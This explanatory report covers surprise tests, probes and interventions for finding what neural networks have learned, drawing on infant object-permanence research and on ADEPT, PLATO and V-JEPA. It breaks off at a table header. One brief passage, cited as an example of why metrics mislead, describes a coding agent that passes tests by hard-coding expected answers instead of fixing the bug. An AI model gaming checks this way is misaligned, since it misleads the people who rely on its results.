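# Finding what a neural network has learned and where its competence ends: surprise tests, probes and internal maps

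## How surprise tests and probes work, and what each can show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody specifies which facts it should learn. A network trained to predict the next frame in millions of video clips may have learned that objects still exist when hidden behind other objects, or it may instead have learned regularities in the pixels that usually lead to the same predictions. Its training score can be the same in both cases, but the difference matters when someone uses the network on scenes unlike those it trained on.

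Researchers can find out what a neural network has learned in two ways. The first is to test it with scenes designed so that a system with the right expectation responds differently from one without it. Much of this technique comes from psychologists who study infants and animals, which cannot explain themselves either. The second is to record the network's internal activity and search it for the information that the behaviour would need. Both approaches also help to locate a *competence boundary*, the conditions of difficulty, content or presentation beyond which an ability stops working.

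### The screen and the box

The outside method grew out of a dispute about why young infants don't search for hidden toys. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for them the toy has stopped existing. Critics replied that searching requires infants to coordinate two actions, lifting the cloth and grasping the toy, and that young infants are bad at coordinating any actions. A fair test of *object permanence*, the understanding that things persist out of sight, therefore could not require reaching.

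Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, measured how long infants looked instead. They sat 21 infants in front of a wooden screen, hinged to the floor, that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The infants watched the swing repeatedly until their looking time fell to half its starting level, which took about seven trials. Psychologists call this stage *habituation*, or *familiarisation* when every infant gets the same number of trials.

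An experimenter then placed a yellow box behind the screen, and the infants saw two events that alternated. In both, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped against the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, passing through the space where the box stood, and when it swung back, the box was still there. Observers who could not see the stage timed how long each infant looked. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes. Infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, regardless of which event came first.

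This is the original form of the *violation-of-expectation test*, which compares the response to a possible event with the response to an impossible one. The two events should be a *matched pair*, alike except for the feature under test. In the screen experiment the match was imperfect because one swing was longer than the other, and most of the later argument is about that difference.

Infants generally look longer at what is new to them. After habituation, the 180-degree swing was familiar and the 120-degree swing was new, so infants who ignored the box should have looked longer at the possible event, the 120-degree swing. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible one. The experimenters interpreted this as a violated expectation, concluding that the infants knew the box was still there, in the same place, and that solid things cannot pass through each other. Because the test requires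 both pieces of knowledge, equal looking at the two events would not have shown which one was missing.

Baillargeon and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that a long swing is more fun to watch. They showed 22 other infants the same two swings with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. Both events were now possible, and the infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials.

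### Is it only novelty?

The best-developed rival account attributes the longer looking to a preference for the familiar. Infants prefer to look at what is familiar until they have finished taking it in, and only then prefer new things. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that the infants in the screen experiment were still taking in the familiar 180-degree swing, and that this alone would make them look longer at the impossible event.

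Their model makes the problem exact. Let L be the general level of looking. Let CS be the effect of a change in the screen's swing since habituation, which counts as plus if the swing has changed and minus if it has not. CB does the same for the presence of the box. P is the effect of impossibility, plus for an impossible event and minus for a possible one. After habituation to the 180-degree swing with no box, the predictions are:

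- looking at the impossible event = L − CS + CB + P
- looking at the possible event = L + CS + CB − P
- difference = 2P − 2CS

The difference is positive if impossibility matters to infants (P above zero), but also if it doesn't and they prefer the familiar swing (P at zero, CS below zero). The original data cannot distinguish these two cases.

Bogartz and colleagues habituated three groups of twelve infants, each to a different event, including the impossible one, then tested every infant on all three events and a fourth. They concluded that familiarity and novelty, not impossibility, governed how long the infants looked. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, which is consistent with this account.

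*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) gives the reply from the method's defenders. Baillargeon ran the original experiment, and the paper states that it is not neutral between theories, but its arguments are good. If infants had looked longer because they preferred the familiar swing, they should still have preferred it when the box stood to one side, and overall they did not. In a later version with infants of three and a half months, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never habituated looked equally at both events. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unfinished processing caused the effect.

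Some experiments have no habituation stage, so infants have no familiar event to prefer. In one, infants of four and a half months saw a hand release a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed put in both cases. They looked longer at the floating box, but not when the hand kept hold of it. This design removes the confound that Bogartz and colleagues could only model, though the result supports the method more than it supports the 1985 finding.

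A larger body of data points the same way. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. From each study they took two differences:

- violation effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event
- novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

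The novelty and violation effects were about the same size, roughly two seconds each, but different factors predicted them. Infants who habituated faster showed a larger novelty effect but not a larger violation effect. Older infants showed a smaller violation effect but not a smaller novelty effect. If infants looked longer at impossible events only because those events were visually novel, the same factors should have predicted both effects. The violation effect was also no different in studies where the expected event was the more novel of the two, which the familiarity account does not easily explain. One test for publication bias suggested that weak results were missing, and another found no sign of bias; the effect stayed above zero after correction.

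The dispute continues. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "Not anymore", arguing that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions. In a reply, Stahl and Kibbe (2022) say that thousands of studies use it. *ManyBabies 5* presents the design of a large study of when infants switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new. Bogartz and colleagues rely on the assumption that infants make this switch.

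Defenders of surprise tests give two cautions that also apply to machines. First, surprise shows what the subject expects, and that expectation can be false. Infants of seven and a half months look longer when a box balances on a narrow support under its middle, even though this is possible. Second, the size of the effect means little, since according to Margoni and colleagues, twice the difference in looking time does not mean twice the surprise.

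### A surprise score for a network

Because the test needs neither speech nor hands, it also suits animals. Margoni and colleagues report that rooks looked longer at three kinds of badly supported object, while chimpanzees reacted to only two. For a network that predicts what comes next, prediction error can stand in for looking time. Such networks are often called *world models*, which are learned systems that predict how an environment will develop.

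The *surprise score* is the model's prediction error on the impossible event minus its error on the matched possible event. A positive score counts as correct. The violation effect in infants is calculated with the same subtraction, and early machine versions of the test, including those given to the object-based models ADEPT and PLATO, use a similar comparison.

Take an invented pair. A ball rolls behind a wall. In the possible clip it comes out on the other side; in the impossible clip it never does. The network predicts each frame from the frames before it, and the error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. Over the four frames around the expected exit, the errors are:

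| Clip | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Impossible | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The surprise score is 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.12, so the network gets this pair right. Comparing the worst frames instead of the means would give 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18. Both scores are positive here, but the choice of measure can change the sign in other clips, so testers have to choose it in advance.

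A single pair proves little, for the same reason the drawbridge did. Moving objects are harder to predict than empty floor. If a visible moving ball adds error m and a real violation adds error v, the score for the pair above is v − m, because only the possible clip contains the moving ball. A network that expects the ball could still fail if m is large.

Adding a second pair, in which nothing rolls behind the wall, fixes this. The possible clip stays empty, and in the impossible clip a ball appears from nowhere, so the score is v + m. If the violation adds the same amount of surprise in each pair, averaging the two scores cancels m and leaves v. A network with no grasp of permanence has v = 0, so it gets one pair right and the other wrong and scores 50 per cent, which is chance.

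Networks are easier to test than infants, who can get fussy, and researchers can run thousands of pairs and report the share with a positive score. The results are no easier to interpret. "Surprise" here means a difference between two errors and does not imply that the network feels anything.

### Layers, activations and probes

Most networks consist of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*, and researchers examine these to look inside the network. A layer with 100 activations represents each input as a point in a 100-dimensional space.

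A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Suppose the quantity is whether a ball is behind a wall. The researcher runs many clips through the network, records the activations h at one layer, labels each clip "ball" or "no ball", fits the probe on some of the clips and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test clips, the quantity is *decodable* from that layer. Repeating this for every layer, or for every position in the image, yields a *representation map*, an account of how information is arranged inside the network.

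The simplest probe is linear. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and labels the scene "ball" if the result is above zero. It is trained to separate the ball scenes from the rest with a flat surface. A more powerful probe is itself a small neural network and can draw curved boundaries.

Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the ball is present exactly when their signs agree. A linear probe fails because no straight line separates the two cases, but a probe with one extra layer can learn to compare the signs and gets every case right. The activations do contain the information in a sense, but in the same sense the raw pixels of the clip already contain it. A layer that works only from the previous layer's output can keep or lose information about the input but cannot add any. Layers differ in how easy the information is to read out, and a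 powerful probe obscures that difference because it does part of the computation itself.

### When a probe fits random labels

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes of networks that process language. They also trained the probe on a *control task*, whose labels carry no meaning. If the probe does well on that task too, its success on the real task is only weak evidence about the network.

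In an invented version for video, a researcher films 2,000 toys, ten clips of each, to find out whether a layer with 100 activations encodes which toys are soft. The researcher trains the probe on eight clips of each toy and tests it on the other two. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin for each toy and gives all ten clips the resulting label. The network cannot have learned these labels, but a probe can still get them right by recognising each toy and memorising its label.

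| Probe | Soft or rigid | Coin-flip labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88% | 61% | 27 points |
| Large, several layers | 94% | 90% | 4 points |

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The large probe is more accurate, but its result is much weaker evidence because it could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising.

Even a linear probe could in general fit any set of coin flips if it had 100 weights and only 40 toys to fit. A researcher can also test the probe on toys left out of the fitting. Accuracy on coin-flip labels then drops back to 50 per cent, while high accuracy on softness suggests that the layer encodes softness in a similar way across toys. Comparing the result with that of the same probe on an untrained network, or on the raw pixels, shows how much the training contributed.

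### Comparing similarities, and changing the activity

*Representational similarity analysis*, which comes from neuroscience, needs no probe. The researcher measures how far apart a layer's activations are for every pair of scenes and puts the distances in a table. The researcher then computes how well this table agrees with a second one, which holds the distances predicted by a hypothesis or measured in another network or a brain. If a scene with a hidden ball lies closer to a scene with a visible ball than to an empty stage, the layer groups scenes by what is present more than by how they look. The method describes the overall arrangement of the activations and can miss a quantity that takes up only a small part of the activity.

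None of this shows that the network uses the information. To find out, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. They can erase some activations, replace them with activations from another scene, or shift them in a chosen direction.

A linear probe supplies a direction to push in. Replace h by

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b)w / ‖w‖²

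where ‖w‖ is the length of w. This moves the point straight across the probe's boundary to the same distance on the other side, so that w·h′ + b = −(w·h + b). A scene that the probe read as "ball" now reads as "no ball". If the network then predicts that nothing will come out from behind the wall, the direction matters to its predictions. If it goes on predicting a ball, perhaps it does not use that direction, or perhaps it holds a second copy elsewhere.

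A change in the output also needs careful interpretation, because a large push can move the activity somewhere it never goes in normal use, and the prediction may then become incoherent. A push of the same size in a random direction is a sensible control. The change is informative when it is specific, as when the ball vanishes from the prediction but the wall, floor and lighting stay the same.

### Failing without lacking the ability, passing without having it

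Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a subject is able to do, from *performance*, what it does in a given test. Piaget's infants may have failed to search because they could not control their hands well enough. Looking tests can also understate competence. In one experiment with infants of four and a half months, girls reacted when an object rolled through an obstacle and boys did not. Margoni and colleagues attribute this to depth perception, which matures later in boys and left them unable to tell whether the obstacle was in the way. With a clearer layout, both sexes reacted at two and a half months.

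Abilities can also be uneven, which no single test would reveal. Infants notice at about three and a half months when a tall object disappears behind a short screen, but they do not notice the same impossibility with containers until seven and a half months, with covers until twelve and with tubes until fourteen. Testing only with screens would therefore overestimate what they understand, and testing only with tubes would underestimate it.

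A video network can fail for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. The ball may stay hidden for longer than the length of video the network can process at once. The clips may be crude animations when the network was trained on filmed scenes, or errors on a busy background may outweigh the error on the ball. Researchers can reduce each of these difficulties while keeping the violation, and see whether the score improves.

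Passing a surprise test can mislead as easily as failing one. In 1985, Baillargeon and colleagues staged the impossible event by switching the lights between two identical stages halfway through. This made a slight flicker that the possible event lacked, so an infant who reacted only to the flicker would have seemed to understand solidity. To guard against this, they put the same flicker into the habituation trials. Similarly, if editing a video leaves a seam in the impossible clip, a network can respond to the seam without having learned anything about objects.

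### The case for testing behaviour and the case for looking inside

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for behavioural tests of multi-step agents built on language models, because different strategies can earn the same score. For example, two coding agents can both make failing tests pass, one by fixing the bug and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. A metric can therefore give two agents the same value even though they differ in a property people care about, such as robustness. A behavioural test is a further measurement of what the agents do that gives different results whenever that property differs.

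Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison of walking robots in which a simple oscillator, which does not use sensor readings, was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept walking. Testing behaviour was enough to discover this, without examining the inside of either system. Cherep and colleagues regard the study of internal mechanisms as complementary to such tests. It can support strong claims about causes within a system, but its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They also warn that failing to detect a capacity does not prove that it is absent.

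The infant dispute also supplies an argument for measuring what happens inside a system. Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, point out that looking depends on many processes, including vision, attention and reasoning about objects, which are hard to tell apart using behaviour alone. They scanned 32 adults who watched videos in the style of infant experiments. Early visual regions responded equally to expected and unexpected events, which counts against an explanation based on visual features. A region involved in physical reasoning responded more to unexpected physical events in particular. The study tested only adults, and the analysis used only the first two of four runs because the effect faded after that, a possibility the team had planned for. Even so, looking times alone could not have provided this evidence.

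The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A behavioural test can separate two systems only if somebody thinks of a situation in which they act differently, and internal evidence can suggest which situation to try. But a probe can find only the quantity researchers chose to look for, and they usually rely on behaviour to decide which quantities are worth testing for.

### What each result licenses

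A positive surprise score shows that the network is sensitive to some difference between the possible and the impossible event. Whether that is the intended difference depends on how well the two events are matched in other respects. A successful probe shows that a quantity can be decoded from a given place in the network, and good selectivity makes it less likely that the probe learned to compute the quantity itself. An intervention that changes the output in the predicted way shows that the network uses what was changed, at least in the scenes tested.

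Surprise tests and probes can give different results. A network may fail the surprise test even though a probe can easily recover the hidden ball's position from its middle layers. The network then has the information but either doesn't use it or loses it before making the prediction, and an intervention can help to tell which. A network may also pass the test while every probe for the ball fails. The first explanations to check are then a shortcut in the clips and a probe applied to the wrong layer.

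## Infant physics experiments given to object-based models: ADEPT and PLATO

The violation-of-expectation test came to machine learning in 2018. Researchers who wanted networks to learn everyday physics often scored them on how accurately they predicted the next moments of a scene. In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018), Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind explained why that score is hard to interpret. A network that has the right concept may still score worse because it places a ball a few pixels off. A good prediction usually depends on several concepts at once, so it does not show which of them the network has. The team proposed testing one concept at a time with pairs of videos modelled on infant experiments.

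Two later systems, ADEPT in 2019 and PLATO in 2022, represent a scene as a list of separate objects, and their builders concluded that this was why the systems did well. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but the claim about objects still matters for later video models.

### The 2018 network, which had no objects

Piloto and colleagues used a fairly generic network with a memory. Before each frame, it uses the frames so far to compute a probability distribution over 256 internal numbers (the *prior*). After processing the frame, it computes an updated distribution (the *posterior*). They defined surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. They chose it because earlier studies had found that it predicts how long people look at something. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the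 divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, so a shift of 0.2 gives a surprise of 0.02 and a shift of 2 gives a surprise of 2.

The tests covered five concepts: objects persist, keep their features, move along continuous paths, do not pass through each other, and stay inside a container when it moves. The training videos showed only possible events, but they included controls that ended like the impossible test events. In the continuity test, for example, a ball rolls behind one pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. In the matching control, a large block hides the gap, so the ball can cross it unseen and is visible in exactly the same places. These controls prevent a network from reacting merely because the ending is unfamiliar.

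When a separate network was trained for each concept, average surprise was higher for the impossible videos in all five tests, although individual pairs varied a lot. A single network trained on all the concepts showed the effect for four of them but not for containment. The team also turned the network's prior back into pictures. In one impossible video, a plank falls on a cube and ends up flat on the floor, but the network's predicted picture showed the plank propped up on the cube.

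In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues wrote that genuine intuitive physics was unlikely to emerge in a generic network trained in the ordinary way. The 2018 results are only weak evidence against this, because the training videos closely resembled the test videos. Two of Lake's co-authors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Tomer Ullman, later helped build ADEPT.

### ADEPT: a physics engine and a set of guesses

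Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, wanted to formalise what infants expect of objects, and to build a vision system on the same principles. ADEPT stands for "Approximate Derenderer, Extended Physics, and Tracking". It processes a video frame by frame:

1. One network cuts the frame into separate objects, and another estimates the size, position, rotation and velocity of each. The description is deliberately coarse. Large thin things, usually screens, become flat boxes, and everything else becomes an ellipsoid, so a toy truck and a rabbit look much the same.
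2. A physics engine, software of the kind that video games use, moves the objects forward by one frame. ADEPT runs it on many guesses about the scene at once, with some randomness in each.
3. ADEPT compares each guess with the next frame and gives more weight to the guesses whose object outlines fit. It then redraws the set, so that likely guesses multiply and unlikely ones die out. This procedure is called *particle filtering*, and it lets ADEPT keep track of an object behind a screen.
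4. The surprise at that frame is −log Σ wₘ p(o | sₘ), where wₘ is the weight of guess sₘ and p(o | sₘ) is the probability of the observation o if that guess is right.

Under ordinary physics, every guess gives a vanishing object a probability close to zero, so the filter would have no plausible guess to continue from. The "extended" physics therefore allows an object, very rarely, to appear, disappear or change velocity without a cause.

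Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen and ADEPT holds 100 equally weighted guesses (the numbers here are invented). In one of them, the ball has vanished. When the screen drops, a guess that fits the new frame gives that frame a probability of 0.5, and one that doesn't fit gives it 0.001.

- If the ball is there: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.495, and the surprise is −ln 0.495 ≈ 0.7.
- If the ball is gone: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006, and the surprise is −ln 0.006 ≈ 5.1.

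The surprise score for the pair is the second figure minus the first, about 4.4. Once the ball is gone, the guess without the ball carries 83 per cent of the weight, so another empty frame causes little surprise. Surprise in ADEPT therefore comes in short spikes, and Smith and colleagues used the highest spike as the score for the whole video.

ADEPT's builders supplied its physics engine, so it did not learn physics from video. They trained only the networks that describe the objects. The experiment tests whether coarse object descriptions and a simulator are enough to produce an infant's reactions, but it cannot show whether a network could learn the physics by itself.

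### Eight scenarios, and the one that puzzled people too

The test set had 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, and none of the tracked objects had appeared in training. Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with three networks that have no explicit objects. The table gives the share of pairs in which the impossible video received the higher surprise. Chance is 50 per cent. The last column gives the best score among the three networks in each row, which favours them in the comparison with ADEPT.

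| Scenario | Impossible event | ADEPT | Best network without objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | An object appears from behind a screen | 77% | 63% |
| Vanish | An object disappears behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| Overturn (short) | A screen swings through an object | 79% | 81% |
| Overturn (long) | The same, then the screen swings back and the object is there | 73% | 84% |
| Discontinuous (invisible) | An object gets from one screen to another without crossing the gap | 79% | 77% |
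| Discontinuous (visible) | One object crosses the gap in view, but two are there at the end | 80% | 82% |
| Delay | An object gets across behind a wide screen far too fast | 76% | 60% |
| Block | An object ends up on the far side of a solid wall | 68% | 52% |

Only ADEPT beat chance in every scenario. Smith and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 79 per cent for ADEPT, against 63 per cent for the best of the other networks. But in four of the eight scenarios, including both versions of the 1985 drawbridge experiment, another network came close to ADEPT or beat it, so object representations were clearly not needed there.

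One of the networks scored 29 per cent on Delay, well below chance. The possible video in that pair ends with two objects on the stage and the impossible one ends with one, so the network may have made more errors on the possible video only because it had more objects to predict. A single matched pair cannot rule this out.

Smith and colleagues also asked 60 adults to rate how surprising they found a sample of the videos, from 0 to 100. ADEPT performed at near-human levels in six of the eight scenarios but differed substantially from the adults in the other two, Create and Block. On the same videos, the other networks did not beat chance in more than half of the scenarios.

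In the Delay scenario, an object goes behind a screen and comes out the other side almost at once, so it must have teleported or sped up enormously. MIT News' *Helping machines perceive some laws of physics* reported that neither people nor ADEPT reacted to this as clearly as to other violations. A follow-up with the same videos, *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2020), found that people consistently rated Delay the least surprising of the eight violations, though still more surprising than its physically possible versions. When asked to explain it, they most often said that the object had teleported.

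The follow-up also asked 60 people to press a key whenever something surprised them. In many of the scenarios, ADEPT's surprise spiked at roughly the same moments as people's key presses, after the researchers had fitted a threshold and a reaction time of about one second to the human data. In the long drawbridge event, 51 per cent of responses marked two surprises, when the screen passed through the object and when the object came back into view. ADEPT also produced two spikes, because its guesses had the object disappearing and then reappearing rather than the screen going through it.

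ADEPT stores object positions explicitly, so researchers can look them up without a probe, and they can trace its mistakes the same way. In one Block video, the first stage correctly located the object on the far side of the wall, but ADEPT's guesses left it on the near side. ADEPT scores a mismatch by straight-line distance and ignores what lies in between, so a later step treated the small jump through a solid wall as a measurement error and discarded the correct location.

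### PLATO: learning the physics from video

In 2022 the DeepMind team followed up with PLATO, short for "Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects". According to Scientific American's *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World*, Luis Piloto, who led the work, said at a press conference that psychologists think people understand the physical world through objects, so a system built that way seemed the most promising approach.

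PLATO receives each frame together with a *segmentation mask*, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. One network compresses the visible part of each object into an *object code* of 16 numbers. It learned by rebuilding the picture of the object from the code. The team then kept that network unchanged and trained another, the predictor, to predict every object's code in the next frame from the codes in all the frames so far. The predictor keeps a separate memory for each object and computes how the objects might affect one another. Unlike ADEPT, PLATO has no physics engine and has to learn how objects move.

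PLATO's object codes were partly readable. Changing a single number in a code and turning the code back into a picture could shift the object or change its height or width, although nobody had labelled those properties during training. This shows how PLATO represents an object in view, but not what the predictor's memory stores about an object out of sight.

The team built the Physical Concepts dataset for training and testing. Its training set has 300,000 two-second videos of simulated objects rolling, colliding, falling into containers and passing behind a curtain. All of these events are possible, and none is a test event. This answers the main complaint about the 2018 study.

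The test part covers five concepts, with 5,000 sets of four videos for each. Every set has two possible videos that share one frame. The team made two impossible videos by cutting both at that frame and joining the beginning of each to the end of the other. For continuity, where the recipe differed slightly, one possible video shows a ball rolling behind two pillars and the other shows the pillars alone. In one impossible video the ball is missing between the pillars, and in the other it appears only there. Together, the impossible videos contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames as the possible ones, so a network that processes only one or two neighbouring frames at a time cannot tell them apart.

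Let I be the total squared pixel error on the two impossible videos and P the total on the two possible ones. A set counts as correct if I is greater than P. The team also reported the relative surprise, (I − P) / (I + P), which adjusts for some scenes being harder to predict than others.

The team tested whether representing objects separately mattered by building "flat" versions of PLATO with a single code for the whole scene. One version had a code of 16 numbers. The stronger one had 128, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more weights than PLATO's. The table shows mean accuracy over five training runs.

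| Concept | PLATO | Stronger flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia: a ball bounces off a block at the right angle | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity: objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence: hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep their features and places | 66% | 49% |

PLATO beat chance on all five concepts. The flat model was at chance on three and varied widely between runs on the other two. The team reported above-chance accuracy for it on both of those, although the test for directional inertia gave p = 0.065, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Directional inertia is also the test in which the whole event happens in full view, and PLATO led the flat model by only four points on it.

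These accuracies came from small differences in error. PLATO's relative surprise was 0.044 for continuity and 0.007 for unchangeableness, meaning about 9 per cent and 1.4 per cent more error on the impossible videos. But the surprise rose at the right time, peaking for continuity at the frames where the ball should have appeared between the pillars.

The unchangeableness test has a weakness. Some objects in a row swap places while a curtain hides them, and an observer could conclude that they moved by themselves, which infant research would count as a different violation.

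PLATO needed little video to learn the dynamics. When its predictor was trained on only 50,000 videos, or 28 hours, PLATO's average accuracy was 75 per cent, about the same as with the full set. However, the network that produces the object codes had already trained on frames from all 300,000 videos.

The team then tested PLATO on three of ADEPT's scenarios without retraining it. These had unfamiliar objects, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a plank that swings up as well as down. Accuracy was 77 per cent on Block, 79 per cent on the short drawbridge event and 97 per cent on the long one. ADEPT's scores are not comparable, because the team cropped and shortened the videos. These videos also lack the splicing, so differences between individual frames may have raised PLATO's accuracy.

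### Does a model need objects?

Smith and colleagues argue that predictions about objects should carry over to new scenes better than predictions about pixels, because images change greatly with viewpoint, lighting and obstruction while the objects themselves mostly stay the same. ADEPT's results fit this argument but barely test it, since ADEPT also had a ready-made physics engine and the other networks did not. PLATO and the flat models are much more closely matched, and the flat models still did poorly when given extra capacity.

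Even so, the comparison changes two things at once. The flat models lacked both the object codes and the segmentation masks, which came straight from the simulator that made the videos. The masks gave PLATO each object's location. They also listed the objects in the same order in every frame, so the ball kept its place in the list while it was behind a pillar. PLATO therefore never had to match the ball that came out with the ball that had gone in, which is a large part of object permanence.

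The DeepMind team acknowledged this help but gave two reasons why it could not fully explain PLATO's results. PLATO with an untrained predictor received the same masks and showed no effect. In other researchers' work, a model that had masks but did not compute relations between objects also failed. These results show that masks are not enough on their own, but not that PLATO would work without them. The transfer test suggests how much PLATO relies on them. ADEPT's dataset supplied masks in a consistent order for only one of the eight scenarios, so the team aligned the masks for two more by hand and tested PLATO on just those three.

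Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues (2021) gave their model even more help. In *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories*, they trained it on labelled features and rules, such as whether an object is taller than its container. The model predicts the outcome of an event and is then given the true outcome to compare with its prediction. It can form an expectation, but it does not have to detect from the video that the expectation was violated.

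The 2018 network also showed the effect, although it had neither masks nor object codes, probably because its training was so close to its tests. In preliminary work, the DeepMind team had trained object-based and flat models on videos much more like the test events, and the gap between the two kinds of model was considerably smaller. The team called this an informal observation, but it fits their suggestion that object codes make a network more likely to learn rules that hold beyond its training examples. On this evidence, object codes help a great deal when training is limited and the test is unfamiliar, but it goes too far to call them necessary.

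*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question of whether a model needs hand-built object codes to learn intuitive physics. V-JEPA, the model it tested, has no such codes but distinguishes possible from impossible events after training on ordinary video.

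## V-JEPA: surprise at physically impossible videos

V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture) is a network that researchers at Meta built mainly to recognise activities in video and published in 2024. It has no physics engine like ADEPT's and works without the segmentation masks that PLATO needs. Garrido and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, gave it violation-of-expectation tests without further training. In 2025 they reported that it picked out the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one benchmark. Later tests have found that this success holds under fairly narrow conditions.

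### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A network that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf and reflection, although most of that detail is unpredictable and has nothing to do with how objects behave. V-JEPA predicts a *representation* of the video instead, meaning the lists of numbers that another part of the same network computes from it. One step of training works like this:

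1. The training program takes a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and divides it into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep.
2. It hides large regions of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. A network called the *encoder* turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
4. A second network, the *predictor*, uses those lists to predict the lists for the hidden blocks.
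5. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, the *target encoder*, processes the complete clip and supplies the lists that the predictor should have produced.

The program then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce

loss = ‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁

where f is the encoder, p the predictor and f̄ the target encoder, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences.

The network could meet this objective without learning anything if the encoder produced the same list for every input, because the predictor would then always be right. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, V-JEPA's training program never adjusts the target encoder directly. After each step, it sets the target encoder's weights to α times their old value plus (1 − α) times the encoder's weights. With α at 0.998, the target encoder's weights move only 0.2 per cent of the way towards the encoder's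 at each step.

Garrido and colleagues suggest that this training leads the encoder to keep information that helps with prediction and discard the rest. An object's position helps predict the next second of video, while the exact texture of a carpet mostly doesn't. If so, the network might learn to represent objects without being explicitly trained to.

### From prediction error to surprise

For the surprise test, the researchers hide the future instead of parts of the picture. V-JEPA receives C frames as context and predicts the representation of the next M frames. The surprise at time t is the distance between this prediction and the target encoder's representation of what actually came next:

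Sₜ = ‖p(f(context frames)) − g(future frames)‖₁

Here g is the target encoder. It processes the context and future frames together, and the researchers keep only its output for the future frames. They slide this window along the video two frames at a time and average the error over all positions to get the video's prediction error.

Impossible events raise V-JEPA's surprise only slightly. On the object permanence videos of the IntPhys benchmark, the average prediction error for possible videos was about 0.56, and the impossible version of a scene added 0.0078, or about 1.4 per cent. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016, about twice the size of that effect. Comparing the possible and impossible versions of the same scene removes most of this variation, but judging a single video against a fixed cutoff does not. Garrido and colleagues therefore scored single videos by their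 highest surprise at any moment, because a sharp spike is easier to distinguish from the overall difficulty of predicting a scene.

They also had to choose the context length, C. For each physical principle, they tried several values and reported the best accuracy, both for V-JEPA and for the models they compared it with. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the network has the necessary information at all, but it makes the test easier than the infant version because, as they acknowledge, nobody tells an infant which principle is being tested. V-JEPA's accuracy fell only a little when they used one context length for all the principles.

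### Accuracy by physical principle

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. *IntPhys* has simulated scenes, with about 360 videos in its public development set. The two videos in each pair match pixel for pixel except for the violation. *GRASP* has about 4,000 simulated videos covering ten principles. Its designers meant it for judging videos one at a time, so its pairs are less carefully matched. *InfLevel-lab* has about 4,000 videos of real objects. Apart from the violation, the videos in each pair differ only slightly in lighting.

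The largest V-JEPA model scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab. The team ran the same tests on 20 untrained networks with random weights to find out how much of this performance came from learning. If an untrained network scores well above 50 per cent, it must be reacting to some difference in the videos that can be detected without knowledge of physics. The breakdown below averages five training runs of a slightly smaller V-JEPA.

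| Benchmark | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
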